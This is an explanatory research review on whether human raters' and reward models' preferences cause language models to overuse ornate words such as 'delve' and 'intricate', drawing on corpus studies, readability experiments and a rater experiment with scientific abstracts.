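# Do raters and reward models prefer ornate words? Preference as a cause of word overuse in language models

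## How a preference for a word could become a model's habit

Lexical overuse occurs when a language model uses a word much more often than people do in the same kind of text. Chat models such as ChatGPT overuse "delve", "underscore", "intricate" and "tapestry", among other words. Many of these are ornate vocabulary, meaning formal or literary words used where a plainer one would do, such as "intricate" instead of "complex". The habit drew attention in 2023 and 2024, when scientists had begun to draft papers with ChatGPT and the words spread through published abstracts. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used the surplus of such words to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

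It is less clear why models write this way. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, call this "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation" and list possible causes. The words might be common in the models' training text, the architecture or algorithms might favor them, or a request for scientific prose might trigger them. They found little support for the first explanation, because the words are far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's output.

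Human judgment is one possible cause of word overuse. Late in training, people compare a model's answers and pick the better one, and the model learns to write more like the answers they picked. If people tend to pick answers that contain "delve" or "intricate", perhaps without noticing, the model would learn to use those words more.

### How large the overuse is

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage and asked it for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The second passage showed what the human author had written next. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate and "intricate" at 119 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its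 outputs. The researchers note that such words are ordinary enough in fiction but stand out because the model also uses them in news and academic prose.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, used a similar design on news. The study took up to 100,000 news sentences per language and had GPT-4.1-mini complete each one from its first half. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of 100,000 model continuations and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning also ranked high on the overuse lists of 24 of the 34 languages.

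*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times more frequent in short fiction by Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, than in human text. The ratio is so large mainly because people hardly ever write "Elara". Since a name is not ornate vocabulary, the cause of its overuse may not explain the overuse of words like "intricate".

The list of overused words also changes. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analyzed about 639,000 preprints up to April 2026 and found that use of "delve" rose sharply after ChatGPT's release and then declined, while use of "across" and "align" kept rising. We can't tell from published abstracts whether the models stopped using "delve" or writers learned to delete it. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek favor "via" and "beyond"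 in paper titles, neither of which is ornate.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, gives figures for the newest systems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, uses the well-known marks of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do, but it explains what things are not at 12 times the human rate. Graphite sells services around online text, so readers should treat its figures with the same caution as any company's own research. The figures do fit the academic work in one respect, which is that the famous words can fade while other habits remain, so an explanation that covers only "delve" would be inadequate.

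### The stages of training

A chat model begins as a base model, which is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training text.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. In preference training, which comes next, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, and developers use many such judgments to make the model favor the kind of answer that wins. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the judgments to train a reward model, a second network that can score any answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the compared pairs. These stages together produce an instruct model, the kind that the public uses.

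Comparisons of base and instruct models show roughly when in training models start to overuse ornate words. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, the larger Llama 3 base model's most overused words were oddities such as "bananas" and "paperback". The smaller base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because a single output repeated the name 308 times. The instruct version of the larger model used "unease" at 63 times the human rate, "palpable" at 47 times and "intricate" at 27 times.

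Juzek and Ward gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 both human abstracts and abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT-3.5. They measured per-word entropy, which they treat as a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable to the base model (1.62 for human text, 1.63 for ChatGPT's), but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat model (0.89, against 1.05 for the human ones). Juzek and Ward acknowledge that features of ChatGPT's prose other than its vocabulary could explain the difference.

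Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) made a broader comparison in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They had the base and instruct models of six families complete 42,000 PubMed abstracts from before ChatGPT, and counted how often each word occurred in a 50-word window of each continuation. For each word, they computed how far the instruct model's rate exceeded the higher of the human and base rates, then subtracted any excess of the base rate over the human rate. If a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows, the result is 8 minus 2, or 6 percentage points.

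"Crucial" scored 5.2 points on this measure, almost the whole of its 5.3-point excess over human use, so the later stages account for nearly all of its overuse. The instruct models overuse "suggest" by 9.3 points, but the base models already overuse it by 9.6, so the later stages are not needed to explain it. Some lexical overuse is therefore present before any judge has compared two answers.

These studies cannot show which stage of training causes the overuse, because each compares a base model with a finished instruct model that has been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. If the example answers in fine-tuning were full of "crucial", the model could learn the habit from them rather than from preference training. Reinhart and colleagues say that they cannot separate the causes because the companies do not document these stages publicly. Stylistic habits also do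 not all develop in the same way. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) looked at rare word sequences, which most leading models overuse. The excess was small or absent in the Llama models and in the base model of the Olmo family, but in Olmo Think, a version trained to reason at length, it was as large as in the leading commercial models.

### What a judge does

The judge was originally a human rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which the rater converses with the model, receives two possible replies, and marks which is better and by how much. Scales of five or eight steps are common, and the eight-step scale does not allow ties. For the reward model, developers usually keep only which reply won, not by how much.

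The record contains very little about the rater's reasons. She may have preferred an answer because it was correct, tidy, or learned-sounding, and the record would be the same in each case. The chosen answer need not be good, only better than the other one on the screen. Lambert lists several biases that appear in such data, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, and answers that begin well. A preference for ornate vocabulary would be another, and it would be harder to spot than a preference for length, because anyone can count words.

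Human judgments are expensive. Lambert mentions a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, and writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Many new teams therefore use AI feedback instead of human data, so much of the preference data in open projects comes from LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the same two answers a human rater would and picks the better one. The mix of human and machine judgments used for the newest commercial models is not public.

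The claim that raters prefer ornate words is two claims, one about people and one about LLM judges, and each needs its own evidence. An LLM judge is normally an instruct model that already has verbal habits from its own training. If it favors text that resembles its own, a newer model trained on its judgments could pick up "intricate" from it even if no person involved ever liked the word.

### What a reward model learns from pairs

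A reward model has to turn a pile of wins and losses into scores. The usual tool is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the difference between them, called the reward gap. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. As the gap grows, the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred approaches 100% without reaching it.

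The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from a preference, since the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that judges choose the version with "intricate" over an otherwise identical version with "complex" 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A preference of 75% gives a gap of about 1.10, and a preference of 90% gives about 2.20.

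Training produces such gaps gradually. The reward model starts as a language model whose final layer has been changed to output a single number. For each pair in the data, the formula gives the probability that the current scores assign to the judge's actual choice, and training adjusts the network slightly to raise that probability. Suppose "intricate" wins 600 of 1,000 pairs against "complex". Training would widen a gap of zero, which predicts 500 wins, and narrow a gap of 1.10, which predicts 750. The adjustments balance at a gap of 0.41, which predicts about 600 wins.

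Fitting a reward model turns a divided preference into a consistent one. The judges picked the plain word in 400 of their 1,000 choices, but a reward model that fits these data exactly scores the ornate version 0.41 higher every time.

Real preference data are much messier than this, since two answers to a prompt usually differ in hundreds of words, in length and in content. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, emphasizes that the reward model combines helpfulness, honesty and much else into one number. Whether "intricate" itself raises that number is an empirical question. The word may be too rare in the data for the model to learn anything about it, or the model may learn to reward it because of something else in the answers where it occurs.

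### The hypothesis and its tests

The explanation from preference needs three things to be true:

1. Judges choose answers with ornate words more often than they would choose the same answers without them.
2. The reward model learns this as a feature of its own, so that the words raise a score even when nothing else about the answer improves.
3. Training against that score makes the model use the words more often.

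Counting how often the answer with the ornate word won in existing preference data would not settle whether judges prefer the word, because such answers may also differ in length or quality. Suppose, in an invented example, that raters care only about length and pick the longer of two answers 70% of the time. Suppose also that when only one answer contains an ornate word, it is the longer one in 80% of pairs. That answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, a stronger apparent preference than the 60% in the earlier example, although no rater cares about the word. An analyst can correct for length, which is easy to measure, but quality is harder to measure. If the better of two models also happens to be the one that writes "intricate", its answers will win for their content, and raters will seem to prefer the word.

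Two kinds of experiment avoid this problem. A word-swap test compares two texts that are identical except for one word or phrase. A counterfactual rewrite changes one feature throughout an answer, such as its jargon, while keeping the content the same.

Both designs work on reward models as well as on people. An experimenter can have a reward model score thousands of pairs without recruiting anyone, and can calculate each gap directly from the scores. But a positive gap for "intricate" does not prove that the judges' preferences caused it. The reward model was a language model before it was trained on any judgments, and it may already have had a bias toward the word. To trace a gap back to the judges, an experimenter also has to examine their choices.

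Journalists and others have suggested that "delve" is more common in varieties of English that many raters speak, such as Nigerian English, and that the raters passed on their own usage to the models. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of national varieties of English and found none in which the overused words are especially frequent. Most of the national samples contain only about a million words, so this check is rough. It also covers only what people write, and people may well prefer answers with words they would never use themselves.

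Testing the claim about training requires a different comparison, between the same model immediately before and immediately after preference training, with supervised fine-tuning already done in both. The cleanest test would be to train the model twice from the same starting point, once with the ordinary reward and once without its bonus for ornate words. A difference in word frequency between the two runs would then come from the bonus. This is expensive, and few companies release the intermediate versions needed for even the simpler comparison. Olmo's intermediate versions are available, and Juzek and colleagues suggest using its public training data to check whether the words that become more frequent are the ones that the preference data reward.

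How much more often a model uses the words depends on the training procedure as well as the size of the bonus. In RLHF, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Each round can build on the last, so a mild preference might grow into a strong habit. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In DPO, the chat model learns the judges' preferences directly from the pairs. There is no separate reward model to probe, so an experimenter can observe only the judges' choices and the words the trained model uses.

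## How readers judged needlessly long words before chatbots

In one set of experiments, readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words. Most studies of essay grading, however, found that essays with rarer words receive higher marks.

Many writers believe that long words impress people. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86.4% of 110 Stanford undergraduates polled admitted to having used complicated language to make an academic essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds said they turned to a thesaurus to do this. The belief has some basis, since vocabulary size correlates with intelligence. Readers who assume that authors write as simply as their subject allows may also take difficult prose as a sign of difficult ideas. They could then use sophisticated words as a quick proxy for quality, because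 they can notice such words in seconds but need much longer to check an argument.

### Oppenheimer's word replacements

Oppenheimer took excerpts of 138 to 253 words from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature. For the most complex version of each, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, unless the original was longer or no synonym had the right sense. For a moderate version, he replaced every third such word. One applicant's wish to explore "the shape and the meaning of the novel" became one to investigate "the character and the connotation of the narrative".

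Seventy-one Stanford undergraduates each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Oppenheimer scored acceptances as positive and rejections as negative, giving a scale from −7 to 7. The original essays averaged 0.67, the moderate versions −0.17 and the most complex versions −2.1. He found no reliable sign that the effect depended on the original essay's quality, but with about four students for each combination of essay and version, he could have detected only a large difference.

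Replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus can also introduce errors. In the most complex version, the applicant's hope "to know literature well" became a hope "to recognize literature satisfactorily", which is both longer and wrong. Oppenheimer acknowledges that the students may have been marking down bad English.

He therefore ran the procedure in reverse. From 25 sociology dissertation abstracts he chose the one with the highest proportion of long words, and replaced every word of nine or more letters with a short synonym. The result was awkward ("institutionalist perspectives" became "social institution views"), but the 85 undergraduates in this experiment rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent, at 4.80 against 4.26 on a 7-point scale. This is a small to medium effect (0.44 standard deviations). Any damage from mechanical replacement would have lowered the simplified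 version's ratings, so this experiment is better evidence against long words than the admissions essays are.

Another experiment compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Thirty-nine students rated the author's intelligence, and those who read the easier translation gave higher ratings, both when they knew that the author was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6) and when they did not (4.7 against 4.0). This is weak evidence about vocabulary, because the harder translation is difficult mainly because of its tangled syntax. At one point it even uses a plainer word than the easier translation, "try" instead of "endeavor".

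The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer reports p-values below 0.05 for the main results, meaning that differences this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the version of the text had no effect. But his test statistic for the admissions essays, F(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, and the one for the Descartes translations, F(1, 39) = 3.65, to about 0.06. The dissertation result falls almost exactly on 0.05. The admissions result does pass the threshold as a trend across the three levels of complexity (a correlation of −0.24), but the moderate version did not differ reliably from either of the others. It is somewhat reassuring that all three experiments point the same way, but none is strong evidence on its own.

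Direct replications of these experiments are hard to find. FORRT's *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a related study, which failed. That study, published by Alter and Oppenheimer in 2008, tested whether ease of reading affects how distant or abstract things seem. The failure makes effects of reading ease look less dependable, but it does not refute the 2006 results, because the 2008 study measured a different kind of judgment.

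### Processing fluency

Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Earlier experiments had linked fluency to liking and to judging a statement true. He suggests that because it is difficult to tell from one paragraph how intelligent a stranger is, readers may judge by how hard the paragraph was to read.

He tested this by checking whether the link between long words and low ratings shrank when he controlled for how difficult readers found the text. For the admissions essays, the correlation fell from −0.24 to −0.14, as the explanation predicts. For the dissertation abstract, it fell only from −0.213 to −0.196, so difficulty explains little of the effect there.

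Oppenheimer also varied how easy an essay was to read without changing its words. Fifty-one students read the same admissions essay in either Times New Roman or a decorative italic font. Those who read the decorative font rated the author as less intelligent (4.04 against 4.50). The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

The effect reversed when 27 other students read an essay printed either normally or by a printer low on toner. Readers of the faded copy rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, against 4.0 from readers of the clean copy. Oppenheimer had predicted this. He argues that the students could see that low toner made the text hard to read, so they discounted the difficulty and overcorrected. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to apply, since a difficult text can lower or raise ratings of its author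 depending on whether readers notice why it is difficult.

In a footnote on this experiment, Oppenheimer cites his unpublished work with Monin and writes that under time pressure, the cause of the difficulty has to be much more noticeable before readers discount the difficulty. Hurried readers, including raters, should therefore be more likely to hold the difficulty against the author.

### Rare words and essay grades

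In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* (2010), McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy analyzed 120 argumentative essays by native English-speaking first-year students at Mississippi State University. Five writing tutors scored the essays from 1 to 6, after practicing on 20 of them until their scores agreed closely. The researchers used a program called Coh-Metrix to measure 53 features of each essay, including how common its words are in general English.

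Essays with rarer words received higher scores. The correlation between average word frequency and score was −0.35, so word frequency on its own accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Variety of vocabulary correlated with score at 0.20, and the number of words before the main verb, a measure of complex syntax, at 0.34. Together, the three measures accounted for 22% of the variation. None of Coh-Metrix's 26 measures of cohesion correlated with the scores. These measures cover features that help readers follow a text, such as repeated key words and connectives like "because". The tutors gave higher marks to essays that were harder to read, the opposite of what processing fluency would predict.

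These correlations have an obvious alternative explanation. A student who knows the word "stupor" has probably read more than one who does not, and may also argue better. McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy print a high-scoring essay that contains "apathy", "stupor" and "comatose", and note that it also has a clearer thesis and a better structure than the low-scoring essay printed with it. They say they are not advising teachers to tell students to use such language.

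The tutors also worked from a rubric for the SAT, the American college admissions test. The rubric requires "a varied, accurate, and apt vocabulary" for the highest score and includes "weak vocabulary" in its description of a score of 3. The tutors were partly following instructions when they rewarded vocabulary, so their scores are weaker evidence of their own taste than a free choice would be.

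Researchers have found much the same correlation among people writing in a second language. Ul-Huda's master's thesis, *Does Lexical Frequency affect rater judgement of essays?* (2019), reviews this work and describes some exceptions. In a 2015 study by Xie, students who took risks with rare words received lower scores, but they also made the most errors. Engber found in 1995 that varied vocabulary was most closely linked to high scores when it was free of errors. Graders seem to give no credit for misused rare words.

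### Experiments on graders

Only a few experimenters have changed an essay's vocabulary and measured the effect on its grade. Ul-Huda took an essay of about 350 words written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and made one version with more common words and another with rarer ones. The versions differed in 42 of 179 content words, or 23.5%, but had the same topic, argument, sentence structure and grammatical errors. Fourteen graders scored both versions among seven other essays, which made them less likely to recognize the repeat.

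The average scores did not differ reliably (p = 0.70), and the graders' comments mostly concerned things other than vocabulary. This is the cleanest test of rare words in the grading research, but with only 14 graders, it would miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than detect it. The change in vocabulary may also have been too mild to affect scores, as Ul-Huda acknowledges. He had to keep both versions believable as the work of an intermediate learner, which ruled out very ornate words.

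An earlier experiment by Fritz and Ruegg, which Ul-Huda also describes, used 27 versions of one essay, with low, medium or high levels of accuracy, variety and rarity in the vocabulary. Only accuracy had a significant effect on the vocabulary score. Scores tended to rise from low to medium rarity and fall from medium to high, but not significantly. The most elaborate version contained phrases such as "our mortal torso". Some graders gave manipulated essays a zero, perhaps because they suspected that students were playing a trick.

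In a 2019 study, Vögelin and colleagues gave 37 trainee English teachers in Switzerland four essays each, with the vocabulary made either richer or poorer, and the teachers scored the richer versions higher. The teachers also gave those versions better marks for grammar, although the experimenters had set out to change only the vocabulary. We would expect this if graders use vocabulary as a quick proxy for other qualities. However, the words in the richer essays were both rarer and more varied, and as Ul-Huda points out, the design cannot separate the two. Graders who disliked repetition but didn't care about rare words would have given the same scores.

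### Why the two sets of results can both be true

Part of the difference is whether the words were needed. Oppenheimer chose his replacements only for their length, and he says that readers may well approve of a long word when it is the best one for the occasion. Students writing their own essays choose rare words at least partly because they fit. Chatbots' overused words fall somewhere in between. Unlike many of the thesaurus replacements, "intricate" is usually correct where a model uses it, but it often means no more than "complex" would.

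The readers also differed in skill and in what they judged. The tutors were grading the writing itself, and they were practiced readers of student essays, so they probably read rare words with little effort. Most of Oppenheimer's students were judging a person's intelligence. The students were good readers too, and he warns that the results might not hold for the wider population. Experts in a field might react the opposite way, because they find its jargon easy and may take plain wording as a sign of an outsider.

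Rare words may have no effect on graders, in which case there is no disagreement to explain. Better writers would use rarer words and also get higher marks for their arguments, which would produce the correlation that McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy found. Ul-Huda's null result is consistent with this explanation, but the Swiss result gives some reason to doubt it.

None of these studies compared careful reading with skimming. Oppenheimer's students mostly had a week to complete a packet of short questionnaires, while Ul-Huda's graders had an hour to grade nine essays and write comments, or less than seven minutes per essay. Skimming could make readers rely more on impressive vocabulary, because they have no time to check the content, but it could also make them less patient with sentences they must read twice.

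### What a paid rater might do

A rater who compares chatbot answers has yet another kind of task. She may have little interest in the topic, and if she is paid per comparison, she has a reason to hurry.

If processing fluency governs a rater's choice, she should prefer the plainer answer. The dissertation experiment gives a rough upper estimate of how strong that preference would be. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen reader of the simplified version would rate the author above a randomly chosen reader of the original about 62% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of about 0.5 in favor of plain words. But Oppenheimer had replaced every long word he could in a 144-word passage. One "intricate" in a long answer should matter far less, especially since most raters know the word and can read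 it without effort. Typicality bias, a preference for text to which a base model assigns higher probability, would also favor the plain version where the plain word is more predictable.

If a rater treats sophisticated words as a sign of quality, she should prefer the ornate answer. Her preference should be stronger when she can't check the facts, or when she is instructed to reward good writing, as under the SAT rubric. It should weaken or reverse if the words don't fit the context or are so frequent that she notices them.

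A word-swap test can separate these possibilities. The ornate version should win less than half of the time if the fluency account is right, more than half if the proxy account is right, and half if raters reward only the skill that tends to accompany rare words.

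## The first test with raters: abstracts with and without "delve"

In 2024, Juzek and Ward showed 201 people in India pairs of scientific abstracts, some of which contained words that ChatGPT overuses, and asked which abstract in each pair they preferred. The participants had no reliable preference overall. They tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, but by then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing.

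### Finding the focal words

The experiment needed a list of words that ChatGPT overuses. People had been collecting such words informally on social media, and Juzek and Ward wanted a method that others could repeat. They used 26.7 million PubMed abstracts and worked in three steps:

1. They compared how often each word appeared in abstracts from 2020 and from 2024, and found about 7,300 words with a statistically significant increase. Some increases had an obvious cause, such as the COVID variant behind the rise of "omicron". The two researchers reviewed the words with the largest percentage increases, removed those that science or world events could explain, and kept any they disagreed about. They stopped when they had 50.
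2. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write a new abstract of about 200 words from each summary, as a scientist might have done at the time. They listed the words that were significantly more common in the new abstracts than in the originals.
3. They kept only those of the 50 words that were also on ChatGPT's list. This removed words such as "mash", which had become ten times more common in PubMed although ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

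The remaining 21 words are the focal words. They include four forms of "delve", three of "underscore", and two each of "showcase" and "surpass". The others are "intricate", "intricacies", "boasts", "comprehending", "garnered", "emphasizing", "realm", "groundbreaking", "advancements" and "aligns". "Delves" had the largest increase, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. It appeared 183 times per million words in the abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote.

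The method finds words that ChatGPT probably spread through the scientific literature, but it uses no information about what readers like. It also favors words that scientists leave in when they edit a chatbot's draft, since a word they always deleted would not become more common in PubMed. Almost all the focal words were becoming more common before ChatGPT's release, so the models may have amplified a trend that human writers started.

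### How the abstracts differed

For each pair, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts of about 100 words for the same paper. One prompt gave four randomly chosen focal words as examples of words to use, and a script made ChatGPT revise the abstract until it contained at least three focal words. The other prompt told it to avoid the 21 focal words and 21 more that Juzek and Ward had found by the same method.

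This produced 200 pairs. In well over half of them, the focal-word abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, usually in a phrase like "This study delves into". Juzek and Ward worried that participants would guess the purpose of the study, so they tested only 15 of these pairs, along with 15 in which the focal-word abstract did not have "delve" in its first sentence. Within each group, they chose the pairs whose two abstracts were closest in length. They also made 30 distractor pairs, in which neither abstract contained focal words, as a baseline.

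ChatGPT wrote the two abstracts separately, so they differ in more than their vocabulary. In a pair about spinal cord injuries, the focal-word version "delves into" the effects of keeping blood pressure "at a specific level". The other version "explores" the same effects but gives the level, 80 mm Hg, in its first sentence. The focal-word version ends by praising "the advancements in comprehending the relationship" between blood pressure and recovery, which gives the reader almost no information. Participants may have chosen the other version because it was a better abstract, rather than because it lacked the focal words.

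Juzek and Ward make a similar criticism of their own design. If a paper does not claim to outperform anything, an abstract that has to include "surpasses" will be worse. Forcing words into the text biases the experiment against those words, so participants might have liked them better where they fit.

The abstracts without focal words also contained some ornate words. The one about spinal cord injuries mentions the "crucial role" of managing blood pressure, and instruct models overuse "crucial" too. Some abstracts that didn't open with "delve" used it later. One, about signaling in bacteria, ends with "delving into the intricate mechanisms". The experiment therefore compared more ornate abstracts with less ornate ones, which would make any preference harder to detect.

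### Participants and exclusions

Juzek and Ward recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and paid them about $15 an hour. The participants were 31 years old on average. Companies publish little about who their raters are, so Juzek and Ward could only approximate those raters.

Each participant judged 20 pairs: 5 test pairs, 10 distractors, and 5 others for practice and for checking language ability and attention. In the attention checks, the middle of an abstract contained an instruction to click the left button. Juzek and Ward discarded the data of anyone who failed one of these checks or completed fewer than 10 pairs, as well as any ratings made too quickly. Their warning for speeding appeared at a quarter of the estimated minimum reading time. For two 100-word abstracts, that threshold is about nine seconds, so participants could skim heavily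 without triggering the warning.

They had expected few exclusions at this rate of pay, but they lost about 40% of the data. Of a possible 1,005 ratings of test pairs, 607 remained, or about 20 per pair. There were also 1,215 ratings of distractors.

The exclusions may have removed some of the people most relevant to the hypothesis. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use certain words as a quick proxy for quality, and participants who rushed or missed a hidden instruction were probably reading this way. But some of them may have been clicking at random, and keeping random answers would have made any preference even harder to detect.

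Juzek and Ward also could not ethically reproduce the low pay, stress and time pressure that raters reportedly work under. They doubt that raters judged many scientific abstracts. They think it more likely that raters judged academic writing in general, and that the resulting habits carried over into the models' scientific writing.

### What the participants chose

Across all 30 test pairs, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference from the distractors was not significant (p = 0.174). Juzek and Ward then used a regression to analyze the pairs with "delve" openings separately from the other 15.

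They call this a logistic regression, which normally expresses results as log-odds, but their numbers make sense only as proportions. They report 0.500 for the distractors and interpret it as no preference. As log-odds, 0.500 would mean that participants chose one side 62% of the time, and no preference would be 0. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which a linear model gave a value of 0.524 and the raw preference was 52.4%, which supports reading the earlier 0.500 as a proportion too.

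When the focal-word abstract opened with "delve", participants chose the abstract without focal words 58.2% of the time (a coefficient of 0.082 added to the 50% baseline, p = 0.023). In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of about 0.33 against the "delve" version. In the other pairs, participants chose the focal-word abstract 51.7% of the time (coefficient −0.017, p = 0.651), a gap of only 0.07 in its favor.

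The result for "delve" needs some caution. Juzek and Ward had planned a single test of all 30 pairs. While making the abstracts, they noticed how often "delve" appeared in first sentences, and they added the regression after exclusions left them with too little data. The regression accounts for differences between pairs but not between participants, although each person could contribute several ratings. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large estimate can reach significance.

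Juzek and Ward's university reported that participants reacted "much more negatively" to "delve" than to other buzzwords. The two groups of pairs differed significantly (p = 0.03), but "much" is too strong for a difference of 10 percentage points in an exploratory analysis.

### How small a preference the experiment could detect

The null result for the other focal words is weak evidence that raters are indifferent to them. Each group of 15 pairs received about 300 ratings. If people choose at random, the standard error of the percentage is the square root of 0.25/300, or about 2.9 points, and the 95% margin of error is nearly 6 points. The measured preference of 51.7% is compatible with a range from about 46% to 57%, so raters could like these words noticeably, dislike them slightly, or not care.

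Suppose that the true preference is 52.4%, the figure from the 2025 follow-up. The number of ratings needed to detect it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.024² ≈ 3,400

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing it, and 0.024 is the distance from an even split. The chance of detecting such a preference is only about 13% with 300 ratings, and about 22% even with all 607.

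These calculations are optimistic because they treat every rating as independent. Ratings from the same person or about the same pair tend to be similar, so they carry less information than independent ratings would. With a group of 300 ratings, the experiment could reliably detect only a preference of about 58% or more, roughly the size of the effect found for "delve".

Juzek and Ward acknowledge in slides for a January 2025 conference talk that the exclusions and the reaction to "delve" left "virtually no chance" of a conclusive result.

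### The backlash against "delve"

People may have reacted to "delve" mainly because it suggested ChatGPT rather than because of its style. In late March 2024, Jeremy Nguyen of Swinburne University in Melbourne drew attention to the word's sudden rise in PubMed. In April, the American investor Paul Graham posted that an email proposing a project to him used "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post had more than 10 million views when the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported on it. Another executive responded with a list that included "delve", "robust" and "demystify", and announced a policy of rejecting any content that contained a word on it.

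Juzek and Ward made the abstracts using a word list from PubMed data they took from May 4, 2024, so their participants probably took part after the controversy. They suspect that some participants had become wary of "delve", since people on platforms like Prolific tend to be young and interested in technology. A wary participant would reject an abstract because it seemed machine-written, however well it read. We can't tell from the choices alone whether participants did this or simply disliked the word or a flowery first sentence.

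If wariness explains the result, we can infer little from it about the raters who helped train the first version of ChatGPT. They worked before its release in November 2022, when nobody associated "delve" with chatbots. They could have liked the word, and similar people could have come to distrust it two years later because the model had learned to overuse it.

The same wariness could affect how later models write if newer raters penalize words they recognize. Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, write abstracts from the same summaries. It used "delves" 23 times per million words, down from 183 for ChatGPT-3.5, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Raters who had learned to reject one famous word but not others would produce this pattern. Juzek and Ward mention this possibility, but also note that OpenAI may have intervened deliberately or that the differences may come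 from their method.

### Did "delve" come from the raters' own English?

Many of the angriest replies to Graham came from Nigerians. One, which the Nigerian news site TheCable reprinted, called "delve" "normal regular parlance" in the country. Within days, the journalist Alex Hern used this observation to explain ChatGPT's style in a Guardian column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Hern, 2024). Hern argued that AI companies hire workers in Africa to train their models, that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, and that the workers passed the word on to the models.

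Hern gives no figures for how often Nigerians use "delve", and the worker he names was a content moderator in Kenya, not a rater in Nigeria. His explanation also differs from the claim that raters prefer ornate words. He writes that workers "provided examples of input and output", which a model would learn from during supervised fine-tuning, without anyone comparing two answers. According to *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That? (2025)*, some people came to accept another explanation, that models picked up the word from Nigerian writing on the internet, which would have happened before any rater was involved.

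Juzek and Ward used the International Corpus of English (ICE) to check national varieties of English, and found the focal words especially common in none of them. But most of ICE's national samples contain only about a million words, which is too few for a word as rare as "delve". In a large collection of mostly news text that they also checked, the four forms of "delve" together occur about 4.4 times per million words. A million-word sample from a country that used them twice as often would contain about nine occurrences. About 4% of samples from a country with the ordinary rate would contain nine or more by chance, so even a real doubling would be hard to recognize.

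Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, counted two-word sequences containing "delve". The written Nigerian part of ICE had 5 among 400,782 sequences, and a sample of American English had 22 among 7.0 million. The Nigerian rate is about four times as high, as Hern would predict. But a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two such sequences, so the 5 Nigerian sequences may come from only three uses of "delve". Chooi also warns that the two collections may contain different kinds of writing.

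Chooi's main test compared two generations of Meta's Llama models. Scale AI, a company that supplies human feedback to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi thinks Meta very likely used Scale AI's workers, in which case Nigerians could have helped train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. Preference training and fine-tuning moved Llama 2's overall pattern of word pairs closer to that of Nigerian English, and Llama 3.1's further away. Llama 2's chat version also avoided contractions, which fits the more formal English that Nigerians learn at school.

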